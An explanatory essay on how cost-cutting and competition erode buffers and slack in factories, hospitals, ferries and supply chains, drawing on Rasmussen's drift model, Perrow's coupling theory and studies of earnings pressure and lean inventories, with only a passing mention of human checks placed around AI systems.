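# How cost and competition remove slack from engineered systems, and whether buffers around AI would last

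## What slack is and what it does

Slack is anything an engineered system or an organisation has beyond what it needs for normal operation, such as goods in a storeroom, an idle machine or a free hour in a timetable. Some slack is accidental, but a buffer is slack that someone has deliberately placed between a disturbance and its consequences, so that, for example, a late delivery does not stop a factory. Engineers, economists and sociologists have studied both for decades, mostly in factories, power grids, hospitals and chemical plants. Companies now also place buffers around artificial intelligence, such as a person who must approve an AI system's action before it takes effect, or weeks of testing before a release.

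A buffer costs money every day but usually helps only on the few days when something goes wrong. Most organisations employ people to cut costs, and most firms have competitors who will cut costs if they do not. Whether a buffer survives this pressure depends largely on who pays for it, who suffers without it, and what sort of slack it is.

The most familiar kind of slack is stock, such as a week's food in a kitchen cupboard, which covers a week when the shops are shut. Another kind is spare capacity, the ability to handle more than the usual load, which people tend to notice once it is gone. *Cut Your Company's Fat but Keep Some Slack*, published in strategy+business, describes a Missouri hospital whose operating rooms were all fully booked in 2002. Emergencies made up about a fifth of the load and displaced operations scheduled long before, and surgeons sometimes operated at two in the morning.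 An outside adviser told the hospital to leave one room unused.

Slack can be spare time, as when a traveller takes an earlier train to make a connection. It can also be distance from a physical limit. A person who weighs 75 kilograms uses half the rated load of a ladder rated for 150. A second check is slack too, though people seldom think of it that way. When a pharmacist rereads a doctor's prescription and finds it correct, the check has taken a minute of paid work and produced nothing.

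### Two machines in a row

A production line might have two machines that each take one minute per part. In *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Gershwin (2016) uses machines that fail on average once in 100 operations and take as long as ten operations to repair. Alone, such a machine works 100 minutes out of every 110, or 90.9% of the time.

Now put the two side by side with no room for parts between them. When the first breaks down, the second has nothing to work on, which engineers call starvation. When the second breaks down, the first has nowhere to put its finished part, which they call blockage. Either breakdown stops both machines. To make 1,000 parts the line must run for 1,000 minutes, in which each machine fails about ten times, and twenty repairs of ten minutes add another 200. The line therefore works 1,000 minutes out of 1,200, or 83.3% of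 the time. The general formula, which Gershwin credits to Buzacott, is

P = 1 / (1 + p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + … + pₖ/rₖ)

where P is output as a share of what the line would make without failures, k is the number of machines, p is the chance that a machine fails during one operation, and r is the chance that a broken machine returns to work within one operation's time. The derivation assumes that no two machines are down at once. In the example each machine adds 0.1 to the denominator, so ten of them in a row would stand still half the time.

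Suppose a shelf between the two machines has room for twenty parts and holds ten. If the first machine stops for ten minutes, the second keeps running on those ten parts, and if the second stops for ten minutes, the first keeps running by filling the ten free places. If the first machine takes twenty-five minutes to repair, the shelf is empty after ten and the second machine is idle for fifteen. A larger shelf absorbs longer repairs and brings output closer to the 90.9% of a single machine, though each added place helps less than the one before. At that limit, the line makes about 1,091 parts in 1,200 minutes instead of 1,000.

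Taking the shelf away saves the owner floor space, handling equipment and the money tied up in half-finished parts. The line makes as many parts as before until the next breakdown, when it makes fewer than it would have with the shelf.

In 1993, Hewlett-Packard learned that a new automated assembly system at its printer factory in Vancouver, Washington, was likely to miss its production target. *Hewlett-Packard Uses Operations Research to Improve the Design of a Printer Production* (Burman, Gershwin and Suyematsu, 1998) describes the system, which cost about $25 million and had essentially no space for stock between stations. The design assumed that stations would work 99% of the time at a constant nine seconds per part, and the early estimate was about 370,000 printers a month against a target of 300,000. When the company measured the first two cells, they worked closer to 97% of the time,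 and the stations' cycle times varied and sometimes exceeded nine seconds. With those values, Buzacott's formula predicted about 125,000 printers a month.

The design had about a hundred process steps in a row. For a line that long, the formula gives an output of 50% when each step is 99% reliable and 24% when each is 97% reliable. Without buffers, small errors in the designers' assumptions add up along the whole line.

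As a modest remedy, Hewlett-Packard added stores of about 200 units, or thirty minutes' work, between the subassembly cells and the main line, three stores of about a dozen units along the main line, and a place for empty pallets. The changes cost $1.4 million. The model now predicted between 250,000 and 300,000 printers a month, and Gershwin (2018), in *Manufacturing Systems Overview*, reports that capacity rose to more than 250,000. The subassembly cells were faster than the main line, so they could refill their stores after a stoppage. At the planned speeds of seven seconds a unit for the cells and nine for the main line, refilling an empty store would take about an hour and three quarters. Between machines of equal speed, an empty store stays empty until the second machine happens to stop, so a buffer needs some spare capacity upstream to work more than once.

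Burman and his co-authors credit the project with $280 million in extra revenue. They had an interest in the method, which a spin-off firm was selling, and the 125,000 was a prediction for a line that Hewlett-Packard changed before it was complete. Still, the model's estimates came within 10% of the output they later observed. These buffers were also unusually easy to justify because stations broke down often and customers bought every printer the factory could make, so the benefit showed in the monthly figures. A buffer against an event that happens once in thirty years has no such monthly evidence to support it.

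### Tight and loose coupling

The shelf changes how tightly the machines are coupled. Coupling is tight when a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry by the sociologist Charles Perrow on his own theory of accidents, lists the features of tight coupling: processing cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, emphasizes that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain time. In Perrow's scheme, a dam is tightly coupled because nothing isolates the failure of one component from the others. A university is loosely coupled because another teacher can stand in for an absent one, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can retract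 a mistaken decision.

Loosely coupled systems, such as universities, also have buffers that nobody planned, because substitutes turn up by luck, while tightly coupled systems, such as chemical plants, have only the buffers their designers put in. If a manager removes a buffer from a university, people will probably improvise around the gap, and the manager may wrongly conclude that a chemical plant would cope too. Yet the pressure to remove buffers is strong in chemical plants because, as Perrow notes, tight coupling can be necessary for the cheapest operation and the highest throughput.

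Perrow goes further and holds that accidents are inevitable, however hard people try, in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. Proponents of a rival theory, high reliability theory, rely on training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level to prevent accidents. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found the rival one wanting, though Perrow is hardly a neutral source. He also concedes that one case counts against him, because the computer failures at the turn of the year 2000 stayed isolated and the world turned out to be more loosely coupled than he and others had thought. The case for buffers requires only that disturbances spread faster without them, not that accidents are inevitable.

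Designers rarely rely on a single buffer where a failure could kill people. Defence in depth means using several independent protections, so that the failure of one does no visible harm. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook argues that a catastrophe takes several failures at once. He counts training, procedures and certification among the protections, along with backup equipment. Suppose three protections each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if they share an electricity supply, one power cut disables all three, and the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer applies.

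Defence in depth also makes it hard to notice when a protection has failed. If one of the three protections fails, the chance of an accident rises tenfold, to one in a hundred, but daily operation looks exactly the same. Cook argues that complex systems always run in something like this state, with faults masked by redundancy. Adding another layer does not always help. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of a reactor core melted in 1979, one of the four failures behind the accident was in a newly installed safety device.

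### Who pays for a buffer

The idle cost of a buffer is what it costs its owner while nothing goes wrong, such as wages for the second checker, rent for the storeroom, or income the empty operating room does not earn. When a failure happens, however, others often bear part of the loss, and that part is the external cost.

Suppose a chemical firm pays $1 million a year for a buffer that would prevent one accident in fifty years, and the accident would do $100 million of damage. On average the buffer saves $2 million a year, twice its cost. But if 60% of the damage would fall on the neighbours, the firm itself saves only $0.8 million a year, and a manager who calculates correctly will drop the buffer. Let c be the yearly idle cost, q the yearly chance of the accident, L the total loss and e the share of the loss that falls on others. The buffer is worth keeping for the firm and its neighbours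 together when c < qL, but it is worth keeping for the firm alone only when c < q(1 − e)L. When c is between these two thresholds, even a well-run firm has reason to remove a buffer that its neighbours have reason to want.

Perrow tells of a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by choosing its risks well. It enlarged the trading staff and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors, short of time, signed up riskier buildings. Losses rose, but the trading gains more than covered them, while the public suffered the additional fires and explosions. Perrow doesn't name the company or give any figures, so the story illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect was.

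### Slack as waste, slack as reserve

In conventional economic theory, a firm in equilibrium has no slack, and any slack in a real firm is inefficiency. Richard Cyert and James March disagreed in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of groups, each of which needs some payment to stay, and defined organisational slack as the difference between the firm's total resources and those necessary payments. Generous dividends and wages higher than the firm needs to pay both count as slack. Cyert and March argued that slack steadies a firm and helps it adapt. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, points out that, in their account, these reserves are often hidden and people use them to escape the constraints that management puts on them. This partly supports the case for cost-cutting, since some slack does exist for the comfort of the staff.

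The empirical dispute over slack is mostly about innovation. Critics say slack weakens the incentive to innovate and pays for bad research projects. Defenders, including Bradley (2010) in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments*, say it funds new projects and better processes. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that both sides are right because more slack brings more experiments but less discipline over them, so innovation should first rise with slack and then fall. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), they reported that survey data from 264 departments of two multinational corporations supported this prediction. Two companies are a narrow base, but *Optimizing Slack Resource Allocation*, which covers 4,045 listed Chinese firms between 1993 and 2021, found that firm performance also rose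 with slack and then fell.

Other results are less consistent. *Saving for the bad times* (2020) followed more than 400 Spanish industrial firms through the 2008 crisis and found every type of slack useful in the downturn. The meta-analysis *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* describes the overall evidence as mixed and finds that slack affects performance partly through what firms do with it.

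None of these studies measured accidents. A department may have more slack than is best for invention and still have nobody free when a cooling pump fails. A manager also can't tell from an inverted U which side of the peak the firm is on, so the manager who cuts slack and the engineer who objects can both cite it. Waste and buffers look the same when the cut is made, because both are idle.

### Three ways to lose a buffer

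People often say that "the margin was cut" when quite different things have happened. The plainest case is deliberate removal. The reinsurer dismissed inspectors, and a factory that switches to just-in-time production, where parts arrive as needed, gives up its stock. In each case someone decided, perhaps rightly, to make the cut and expected a saving, and an investigator can find both the decision and the expected saving in the budget.

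Growth can use up a buffer that nobody has decided to remove. Perrow's example is the American nuclear power reactor, whose design came from the navy. Naval reactors were small and did not have to deliver a huge output continuously. The power industry scaled the design up to make electricity cheaper, reaching a size Perrow considered unsafe. The protections could all stay in place while the load on them rose, so this kind of loss has to be found in the ratio of load to capacity, which does not appear in any budget. When the loss happens in small steps that each look reasonable, it is a form of drift, the gradual movement of normal practice toward the point where accidents begin.

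A buffer can also exist on paper but not work. Perrow borrows the sociologist Lee Clarke's term "fantasy documents" for plans, such as the one for evacuating Long Island after a reactor meltdown, that rest on unrealistic assumptions and extrapolation from minor incidents. The organisation keeps paying for the idle buffer, its budget and load look healthy, and only a realistic test or an accident reveals that the buffer doesn't work. Federal inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before an accident there. Afterwards they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Perrow concludes that inspectors who already know of an accident will find causes for it everywhere. We can't tell from the two verdicts alone which inspection was flawed.

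## Rasmussen's model of drift toward the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to know why large accidents kept happening despite every effort to design safer systems. His answer, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), also explains how an organisation can lose its slack without anyone deciding to remove it. His group began with safety systems for process plants, but accident records led them to study operators, work planners, managers and eventually the law. He concluded that a list of individual errors explains little, because the same daily pressures had shaped everyone's behaviour long before the accident.

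### How ordinary work moves

No set of instructions settles every detail of a job. Two crews who service the same pump may do the steps in a different order or disagree about what to check twice. Rasmussen noted that even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, and that civil servants can go on strike by following every rule. He therefore pictured work as movement through a space of possible ways of doing it. *Going Solid*, a later paper on hospitals, calls the way of working at a given moment the "operating point".

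Three boundaries enclose the space. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure can't cover its costs. If it crosses the workload boundary, its staff have more to do than they can or will accept. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or safety boundary. If people cross it and cannot get back, an accident may follow.

Two steady pressures act inside this space. Workers look for ways to save effort, which pushes work away from the workload boundary, and Rasmussen called this the effort gradient. Managers look for ways to cut costs, which pushes work away from economic failure, and he called this the cost gradient. Together the two gradients push work toward the safety boundary. If the pump crew finds that skipping a second pressure test saves twenty minutes, the crew gets a break and the manager gets more pumps serviced for the same wages, though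 neither wanted less safety. Competition strengthens the cost gradient because, as Rasmussen saw it, commercial success depends on working at the fringes of accepted practice, so a firm that stays well inside them gives up an advantage to its rivals.

People also vary their work for reasons unrelated to cost, such as an absent colleague or a missing tool. Rasmussen compared this variation to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The variation has no direction of its own, but it lets people discover easier and cheaper methods, and the two gradients influence which ones they keep.

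Random variation also makes the trend hard to notice over short periods. Suppose a practice moves one unit each week, with a 55% chance of moving toward the safety boundary and a 45% chance of moving away. On average it moves a tenth of a unit closer each week. After 25 weeks the average movement is 2.5 units, but the standard deviation is about 5, so about three in ten such practices are further from the boundary than when they started. Someone who watches for only those six months can easily miss the trend. After 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, the average movement is 40 units and the standard deviation is about 20, so only about one practice in fifty is further away than when it started.

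Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post on the model, explains that Rasmussen's diagram has a second line, the perceived boundary, because nobody inside the organisation sees the real one. The perceived boundary lies on the safe side of the real boundary, and the strip between them is the error margin. If people work right up to the perceived boundary, the error margin is their only remaining slack, and it shrinks whenever the perceived boundary moves closer to the real one.

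Safety campaigns push work away from the safety boundary. Rasmussen called this effect a counter gradient and thought it could maintain the margin, but only while the campaign continues, because the pressure toward the boundary never stops. A campaign also costs money even when nothing is going wrong, so a manager trying to save money has a reason to end it.

System dynamics simulations, which track quantities that feed back on one another, can reproduce this drift. Under steady pressure for better performance, the simulated organisation's standard of acceptable performance shifts, and its risk of catastrophe becomes very high. These results show that Rasmussen's account is consistent, but not that real organisations behave the same way, because the modellers put the pressures in themselves.

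### Defences that decay out of sight

Rasmussen argued that defence in depth, which is meant to stop drift from becoming an accident, also hides the drift, because someone can violate one protection and see no effect. How far that person can safely go then depends on which protections other people, often in another department, have already given up.

Suppose a company has three independent protections against accidents, each looked after by a different manager. Each protection fails one time in ten, so all three fail together one time in a thousand. Each manager wants to save money. The first removes her protection, which raises the chance of an accident from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and she considers that acceptable. The second makes the same calculation without knowing that her protection is gone, and actually raises the chance from one in a hundred to one in ten. When the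 third does the same, nothing is left to stop the next disturbance. All three do the arithmetic correctly, but the second and third rely on outdated information. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time.

His main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open. The disaster killed 193 people. Rasmussen drew a tree of the decisions that made the accident possible. They came from six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and the operation of the ship. An inquiry into blame would instead begin with the crew members who should have closed the doors.

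Part of the tree concerns stability. It includes the designers' stability analysis and the weight of equipment the shipyard had added. Truck companies also routinely carried excess loads, and passenger managers let too many people aboard.

The rest concerns docking. Operations managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge. The berths at Calais and Zeebrugge both affected how crews had to dock, and the docking procedure changed. Managers issued standing orders and put the crew under time pressure, and unsafe rules of thumb became part of how the captain planned and the crew worked.

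Most of these decisions saved somebody time or money, and none was enough to sink a ship on its own. An overloaded ferry may sail for years without sinking if its doors are shut, and a ferry with plenty of stability has a better chance of surviving some water on the car deck. The person who set the timetable needed to know how heavy the lorries were to judge how much risk a shorter stop in port would add, but another department was responsible for that. Rasmussen observed that an analyst can easily draw the whole tree after the accident, while the people making the decisions are very unlikely to see it in their daily work.

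Rasmussen also claimed that if one person's slip had not set off such an accident, another cause would very likely have done so later. This is plausible for the ship's stability, which no reminder to the crew would have improved. But it goes too far as a general rule, because a device that kept the ferry in port until its doors were shut would have blocked many different slips, whatever had caused them.

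Outside checks can weaken under the same pressure. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) reproduces Rasmussen's map of conflicts in the shipping industry, based on tanker and ferry accidents. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which certify ships, and the two together failed to inform legislators adequately. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition also neutralised the insurers and the national administrations. An insurer that demands more than its rivals risks losing the customer, so it has its own reason to relax a check that the shipowner finds expensive.

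### His doubts about wider margins

Rasmussen did not recommend more slack, because he argued that if engineers widen the distance between normal work and loss of control, people will very likely adapt and use up the difference, as drivers do when they get better brakes. Safety then depends on how easily people can recover once they are near the limit. A new design that moves the limit further away but makes loss of control more sudden can leave the system more dangerous than before. He also expected excessive margins to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure.

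Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to workers, and let them practise near it. Working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a wide margin that shrinks unnoticed, and it can also be more productive. A manager under cost pressure therefore has less reason to oppose this approach than a buffer.

This argument is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on buffers, but it only works if someone can locate the boundary accurately. A margin covers mistakes about where the limit is, which a display of the supposed limit cannot do. Suppose engineers estimate that a tank will burst at a pressure of 100 units, and they may be wrong by 10 in either direction. Running it at 95 is a gamble, even if the gauge has a clear red line at 100. At 80 the tank is safe even if the estimate was too high. Hewlett-Packard's engineers made this kind of mistake about the reliability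 of their stations.

The two remedies also work well together. Anyone can count the parts on a shelf between two machines, so a manager can see the buffer shrinking and ask why. Rasmussen's warning applies most strongly to margins that nobody measures, such as a tired crew's attention.

### Injury rates under financial pressure

Rasmussen drew much of his evidence from disasters. He cited court reports on the chemical plants at Bhopal in India and Flixborough in England, the Zeebrugge ferry and the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, and said they showed organisations migrating toward an accident under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive environment. Chernobyl doesn't fit this description well, because the reactor was run by the Soviet state and had no commercial rivals. Four disasters also can't establish that financial pressure generally makes work more dangerous. That requires comparing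 organisations under more and less pressure, including ones that had no accident.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, made such a comparison using stock analysts' published profit forecasts. Missing a forecast can sharply lower a firm's share price, as when eBay fell one cent short at the end of 2004 and its shares dropped 22%. Caskey and Ozel reasoned that firms that exactly meet the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, are the most likely to have strained to do so. They compared these firms with those that missed the forecast and those that beat it by more.

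UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes the injury records, which came from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and covered 2002 to 2011. The sample contained more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces at 868 firms. It excluded financial firms, where few people get hurt, and regulated companies, which already have outside oversight.

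The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in firms that narrowly met their earnings forecasts and 3.69 in the others. After adjusting for other differences between firms, Caskey and Ozel estimated that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher under the most pressure. Their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), gives a difference of roughly 12%. In a workplace of 1,000 people, that would mean about four more injuries a year.

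The researchers looked for two causes, faster work and lower spending on safety. Among the firms that narrowly met their forecast, 10% more output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to the other firms. On that estimate, faster work explains only a small part of the difference. Injuries also rose where firms cut discretionary spending by an unusual amount. Companies do not publish their safety budgets, so they used a broad category of overheads that includes selling and administration. The cuts may have fallen on training and supervision or on something else.

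The comparison could understate or overstate the effect of forecasts on injuries. A firm that strained to meet its forecast but missed by a cent is counted in the comparison group, which should make the measured difference too small. But firms that just meet their forecasts may also be unusually demanding employers all year, in which case the forecast would have little to do with the injuries.

The exceptions support the pressure explanation. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise an employer's workers' compensation premiums more, and in firms with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can endanger. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, among firms that just made their forecast, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums. Premiums and lost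 contracts shift part of the external cost of injuries back to the employer.

Other studies described by UCLA Anderson Review examined different kinds of pressure. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found higher injury rates in firms that were short of cash or had taken on more debt. They also found that a firm's value falls when its injury rate rises, so shareholders bear some of the loss. Qian and colleagues (2023) found injury rates 10% higher in companies under attack from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Thomas and colleagues (2022) studied pollution, which mostly harms neighbours, and found that American firms released 15% more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecast.

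Some results don't fit this pattern as easily. Workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies and took them private. This makes sense if quarterly forecasts had been making work less safe, and the new owners also want a clean safety record to show the next buyer. But these purchases usually add a lot of debt, which should have made safety worse if Cohn and Wardlaw's result applied in every setting. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where unions and internal oversight are weak. Managers at these firms are also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts create pressure to meet forecasts, but they can evidently also notice when a company is hurting its workers.

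The studies give good support to one part of Rasmussen's model, the cost gradient, but they provide little evidence about defences that decay unseen. Rasmussen distinguished small, frequent accidents at work from rarer ones such as hotel fires and air crashes, and from the very rare catastrophes that a nuclear plant might cause. For small accidents, managers can measure safety directly by counting injuries. They can't do this for catastrophes, because the acceptable interval between accidents is so long that experience gives no guidance. If cost pressure raises injury counts that managers can check every month, it probably also weakens protections whose failure nobody sees. Reactor meltdowns are too rare to test this by counting them.

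### Drift before and after the accident

Critics can object that people recognise drift only in hindsight. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a paper on patient safety, describes it as close to a universal truth that early warning signs are found after a major accident. Rasmussen's own reasoning strengthens the objection. He pointed out that people practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. Drift is easy to find for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 ferries are in service, the crews of 900 have gradually relaxed their procedures, and accidents happen purely at random. About nine in ten investigations will then find relaxed procedures, although relaxing them did no harm. To learn whether drift is dangerous, one must also know how common it is on ferries that never sank, but there are no public inquiries into those ferries.

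Drift can also reverse, and an organisation that recovers is even less likely to be investigated. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, which draws on work by Amalberti and colleagues, describes hospital staff who depart further from recommended practice when they are short of time or resources. At first they may know that this raises the risk to patients and may return to good practice when the pressure eases. If severe pressure lasts, the workarounds can become entrenched. This pattern is compatible with Rasmussen's model, in which work moves as the pressures on it change, but it counts against the idea that every organisation slides steadily toward disaster.

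A related complaint is that the model can explain any outcome. An organisation that has gone thirty years without an accident may be far from the boundary, or close to it and lucky, and no one can tell which unless the boundary can be located beforehand. Rasmussen's answer depended on the kind of system. For a nuclear or chemical plant, engineers must state in advance the conditions under which the design is safe. Simultaneous failure of every protection is far too rare to observe, but staff can observe how often each one fails separately. He wanted plants to keep feeding such data into a "live" risk analysis during operation, instead of using the analysis mainly to get permission to open. He conceded that finding the boundary for less structured work still required research.

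*Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal*, a paper on safety management, says it has long been accepted that counts of bad outcomes cannot capture the true state of a changing system, and that finding adequate early indicators remains a challenge. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains why this is especially hard for software. Many of the useful signals are shares of a total. For example, a team that spends 30 of its 100 weekly hours on repairs might hire more staff and add 50 hours of new development. The share of repairs would drop from 30% to 20% even though the team does as much repair work as before, and an alarm on that share would go off, perhaps for no reason. Software also changes so quickly that a model of its normal behaviour can be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict occurs.

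Rasmussen would have agreed that the problem matters, since he wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Rasmussen and Svedung wanted organisations to set an explicit safety target and compare it with their actual level of safety, without waiting for an accident to reveal the gap. For hospitals, *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* proposes using patients' reports, because patients may notice a decline that staff have stopped seeing.

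Inspectors can detect drift more directly where engineers have written down what their design assumes. If a plant's safety analysis assumes that staff test a standby pump every month, but maintenance records show a test every ten weeks, practice has moved away from the conditions that made the design safe, whether or not the pump ever fails. Inspectors can make this comparison at every plant, including those that never have an accident, and so gather the evidence that court reports leave out.

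## How firms choose their stocks: just-in-time production and COVID-19

Stock is easy to count and doesn't drift unnoticed as a safety practice can, so we can use it to see what firms do with a buffer when they choose its size deliberately. Since the 1980s, many manufacturers have chosen to hold much less stock.

### Why firms cut their stocks

Toyota developed just-in-time production, and other carmakers copied it. According to BloombergQuint's *How Toyota's Supply Chain Helped It Weather the Chip Shortage*, many components reach the assembly plant only days or even hours before workers fit them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories. (Long live inventories.)* traces American enthusiasm for the method in the 1980s and 1990s largely to competition from Japan. Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, cites surveys from 2007 and 2015 in which about 70% of manufacturers had adopted lean manufacturing,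 which includes just-in-time production. American firms' inventories have fallen by about 20% relative to sales since 1970, and Ortiz attributes part of the fall to these methods.

The obvious benefit of holding less stock is that it saves money. If a factory uses $100,000 of parts a day and cuts its stock from thirty days' worth to two, it frees $2.8 million. At 8% interest, that saves $224,000 a year, and the factory also saves on rent, insurance and parts that go out of date.

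Defenders of the method also argue that stock hides defects. Suppose a machine starts drilling holes in the wrong place, and the next station uses 500 of its parts a day. With ten days of stock between them, the next station doesn't reach a bad part for ten days, by which time the machine has made 5,000. With half a day of stock, it has made about 250. Stock can also hide an unreliable machine, because the line keeps running during breakdowns and nobody hurries to find the cause. In *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, Shirouzu quotes a Toyota spokesman who said that lean stocks were partly meant to make the company sensitive to risks in its supply chain, so that it could find the worst bottlenecks and avoid them. Rasmussen wanted workers to see the safety boundary for much the same reason.

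This argument is strong for problems that happen often. When a factory keeps little stock, its managers notice every breakdown of a bad machine and soon have a reason to replace it. But if an earthquake stops a supplier once in thirty years, low stock does not expose that risk in the other twenty-nine. In those years, a lean factory with a vulnerable supplier runs as well as one with a safe supplier, and costs less to run than a factory with a full storeroom.

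### How many days of stock to hold

A firm can decide how much stock to hold by considering one day's worth at a time. The fourteenth day of stock is useful only if a disruption lasts at least fourteen days, so each further day is less likely to be useful than the one before. The firm should hold day n as long as

c < q × P(D ≥ n) × L

where c is the yearly cost of holding one more day of stock, q is the yearly chance of a disruption, P(D ≥ n) is the chance that a disruption lasts at least n days, and L is the loss for each day without parts.

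Suppose holding one day's worth of stock costs a firm $10,000 a year, the yearly chance of a disruption is 5%, and disruptions last 20 days on average. Assume their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so short disruptions are common, long ones are rare, and the chance of one lasting at least n days is e^(−n/20). Each day without parts costs the firm $400,000 in lost profit. The total daily cost to the firm and everyone else, including customers whose own factories stop, is $2 million.

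| Day of stock | Chance that a disruption lasts that long | Expected yearly saving for the firm | Expected yearly saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 95% | $19,000 | $95,000 |
| 14th | 50% | $9,900 | $49,700 |
| 30th | 22% | $4,500 | $22,300 |
| 46th | 10% | $2,000 | $10,000 |

The firm's saving from each extra day of stock falls below the $10,000 cost at about 14 days, while the combined saving for everyone stays above that cost until about 46 days. Holding 46 days of stock instead of 14 would cost the firm about $320,000 more a year and prevent losses of about $800,000 a year. Only $160,000 of those losses would be the firm's own, so it has good reason not to hold the extra stock.

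If the lengths of disruptions are exponentially distributed, the best number of days of stock to hold is T × ln(qL/c), where T is the average length of a disruption. The gap between the firm's choice and the best choice for everyone is T times the logarithm of the ratio between their losses, which here is 20 × ln 5, or about 32 days. Cheaper storage would raise both amounts equally, so the gap would remain.

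Competition can widen the gap. Suppose rivals cut their prices and the firm has to follow, so that it now loses only $200,000 in profit for each lost day. Even the first day of stock then saves it slightly less than $10,000 a year, so it should hold none. The price cut has moved money from the firm to its customers, who now lose more when deliveries stop. The total loss is therefore still $2 million a day and 46 days of stock would still be best, so the gap has grown from 32 days to 46.

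Competition can also favour firms that hold stock. A firm that can deliver when its rivals can't may win their customers, perhaps permanently, which makes a lost day more expensive for a firm without stock. However, customers rarely see how much stock a supplier holds, and in ordinary years they see only its prices.

The rule also depends on a probability that nobody knows accurately. After a few quiet years, the firm in the original example could easily come to believe that the yearly chance was 2% instead of 5%, and it would then hold no stock. At 2%, the best amount for everyone would still be about 28 days.

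### What lean stocks did to American manufacturers

Ortiz, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, measured the benefits and risks of low stock by comparing about 185 listed manufacturers that had adopted just-in-time production with other listed manufacturers. The full sample covered about 2,500 firms between 1971 and 2019. Ortiz identified the adopters, and the year each one switched, by searching company filings and news reports for phrases such as "pull system" and "zero inventory".

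After a firm adopted just-in-time production, its stock fell by about 13% relative to sales, its sales rose by 9%, and its sales per worker rose by 7.5%. Lean firms' sales also grew more steadily from year to year. Ortiz does not claim that the method caused all of these differences, because more productive firms may have been more likely to adopt it.

Lean firms did worse when supplies were short. Ortiz used the economy-wide ratio of unfilled orders to new orders as a sign of supply trouble. Lean firms' sales were 30% to 50% more sensitive to rises in this ratio than other firms' sales. Among customers of the same supplier, lean firms' sales also fell 8.6% more than the others' when severe weather struck the area around the supplier's headquarters. The weather result is weaker evidence because it comes from only 172 firms, a simpler comparison found no clear difference, and a supplier's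 headquarters may be far from its factories.

Ortiz modelled the effect of just-in-time production on a whole economy, which the evidence above does not show. Firms in the model pay a fixed cost each time they order materials. Just-in-time production lowers this cost, so firms that adopt it order smaller amounts more often. Ortiz fitted one version of the model to data from 1990 to 2019 and another to the 1970s and 1980s, when fewer firms used just-in-time production. Profits were 8.8% higher in the 1990–2019 version, and people's welfare, measured in consumption, was 0.38% higher.

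Ortiz then made ordering suddenly more expensive, by enough to shrink the leaner economy by 2.2%, the amount the American economy shrank in 2020. The leaner economy initially contracted by about 1.7 percentage points more than the older one did under the same shock. It also lost more than twice as much output before it recovered, a difference of slightly over $300 billion. When Ortiz made the materials themselves more expensive too, the initial difference narrowed to about one percentage point.

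The sizes of these effects depend heavily on how the model is set up. In the April 2022 version of the same paper, Ortiz (2022) compared the lean economy with one that had no just-in-time production, and found that lean production raised the value of firms by only 1.3% and made the contraction about 15% deeper. Both versions find that leanness raises firm value in normal times and worsens a supply crisis, but their estimates of how much it worsens the crisis differ greatly. Both also treat the 2020 recession as though it came entirely from supply, although closed restaurants and frightened customers contributed greatly to it.

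The trade-off arises because the model's firms ignore the large shock when they choose their stocks. Yet in a column on the earlier version, Ortiz reported that just-in-time production still raised welfare after a shock like COVID-19 was included. The move to lean production may therefore have been worthwhile even if firms now hold far less stock than would be best for everyone.

### Supply networks close to collapse

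In Ortiz's model, all firms buy materials in one market. Real manufacturers often need a particular part from a particular supplier, who needs particular parts in turn. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, studied what happens when each of these relationships can fail.

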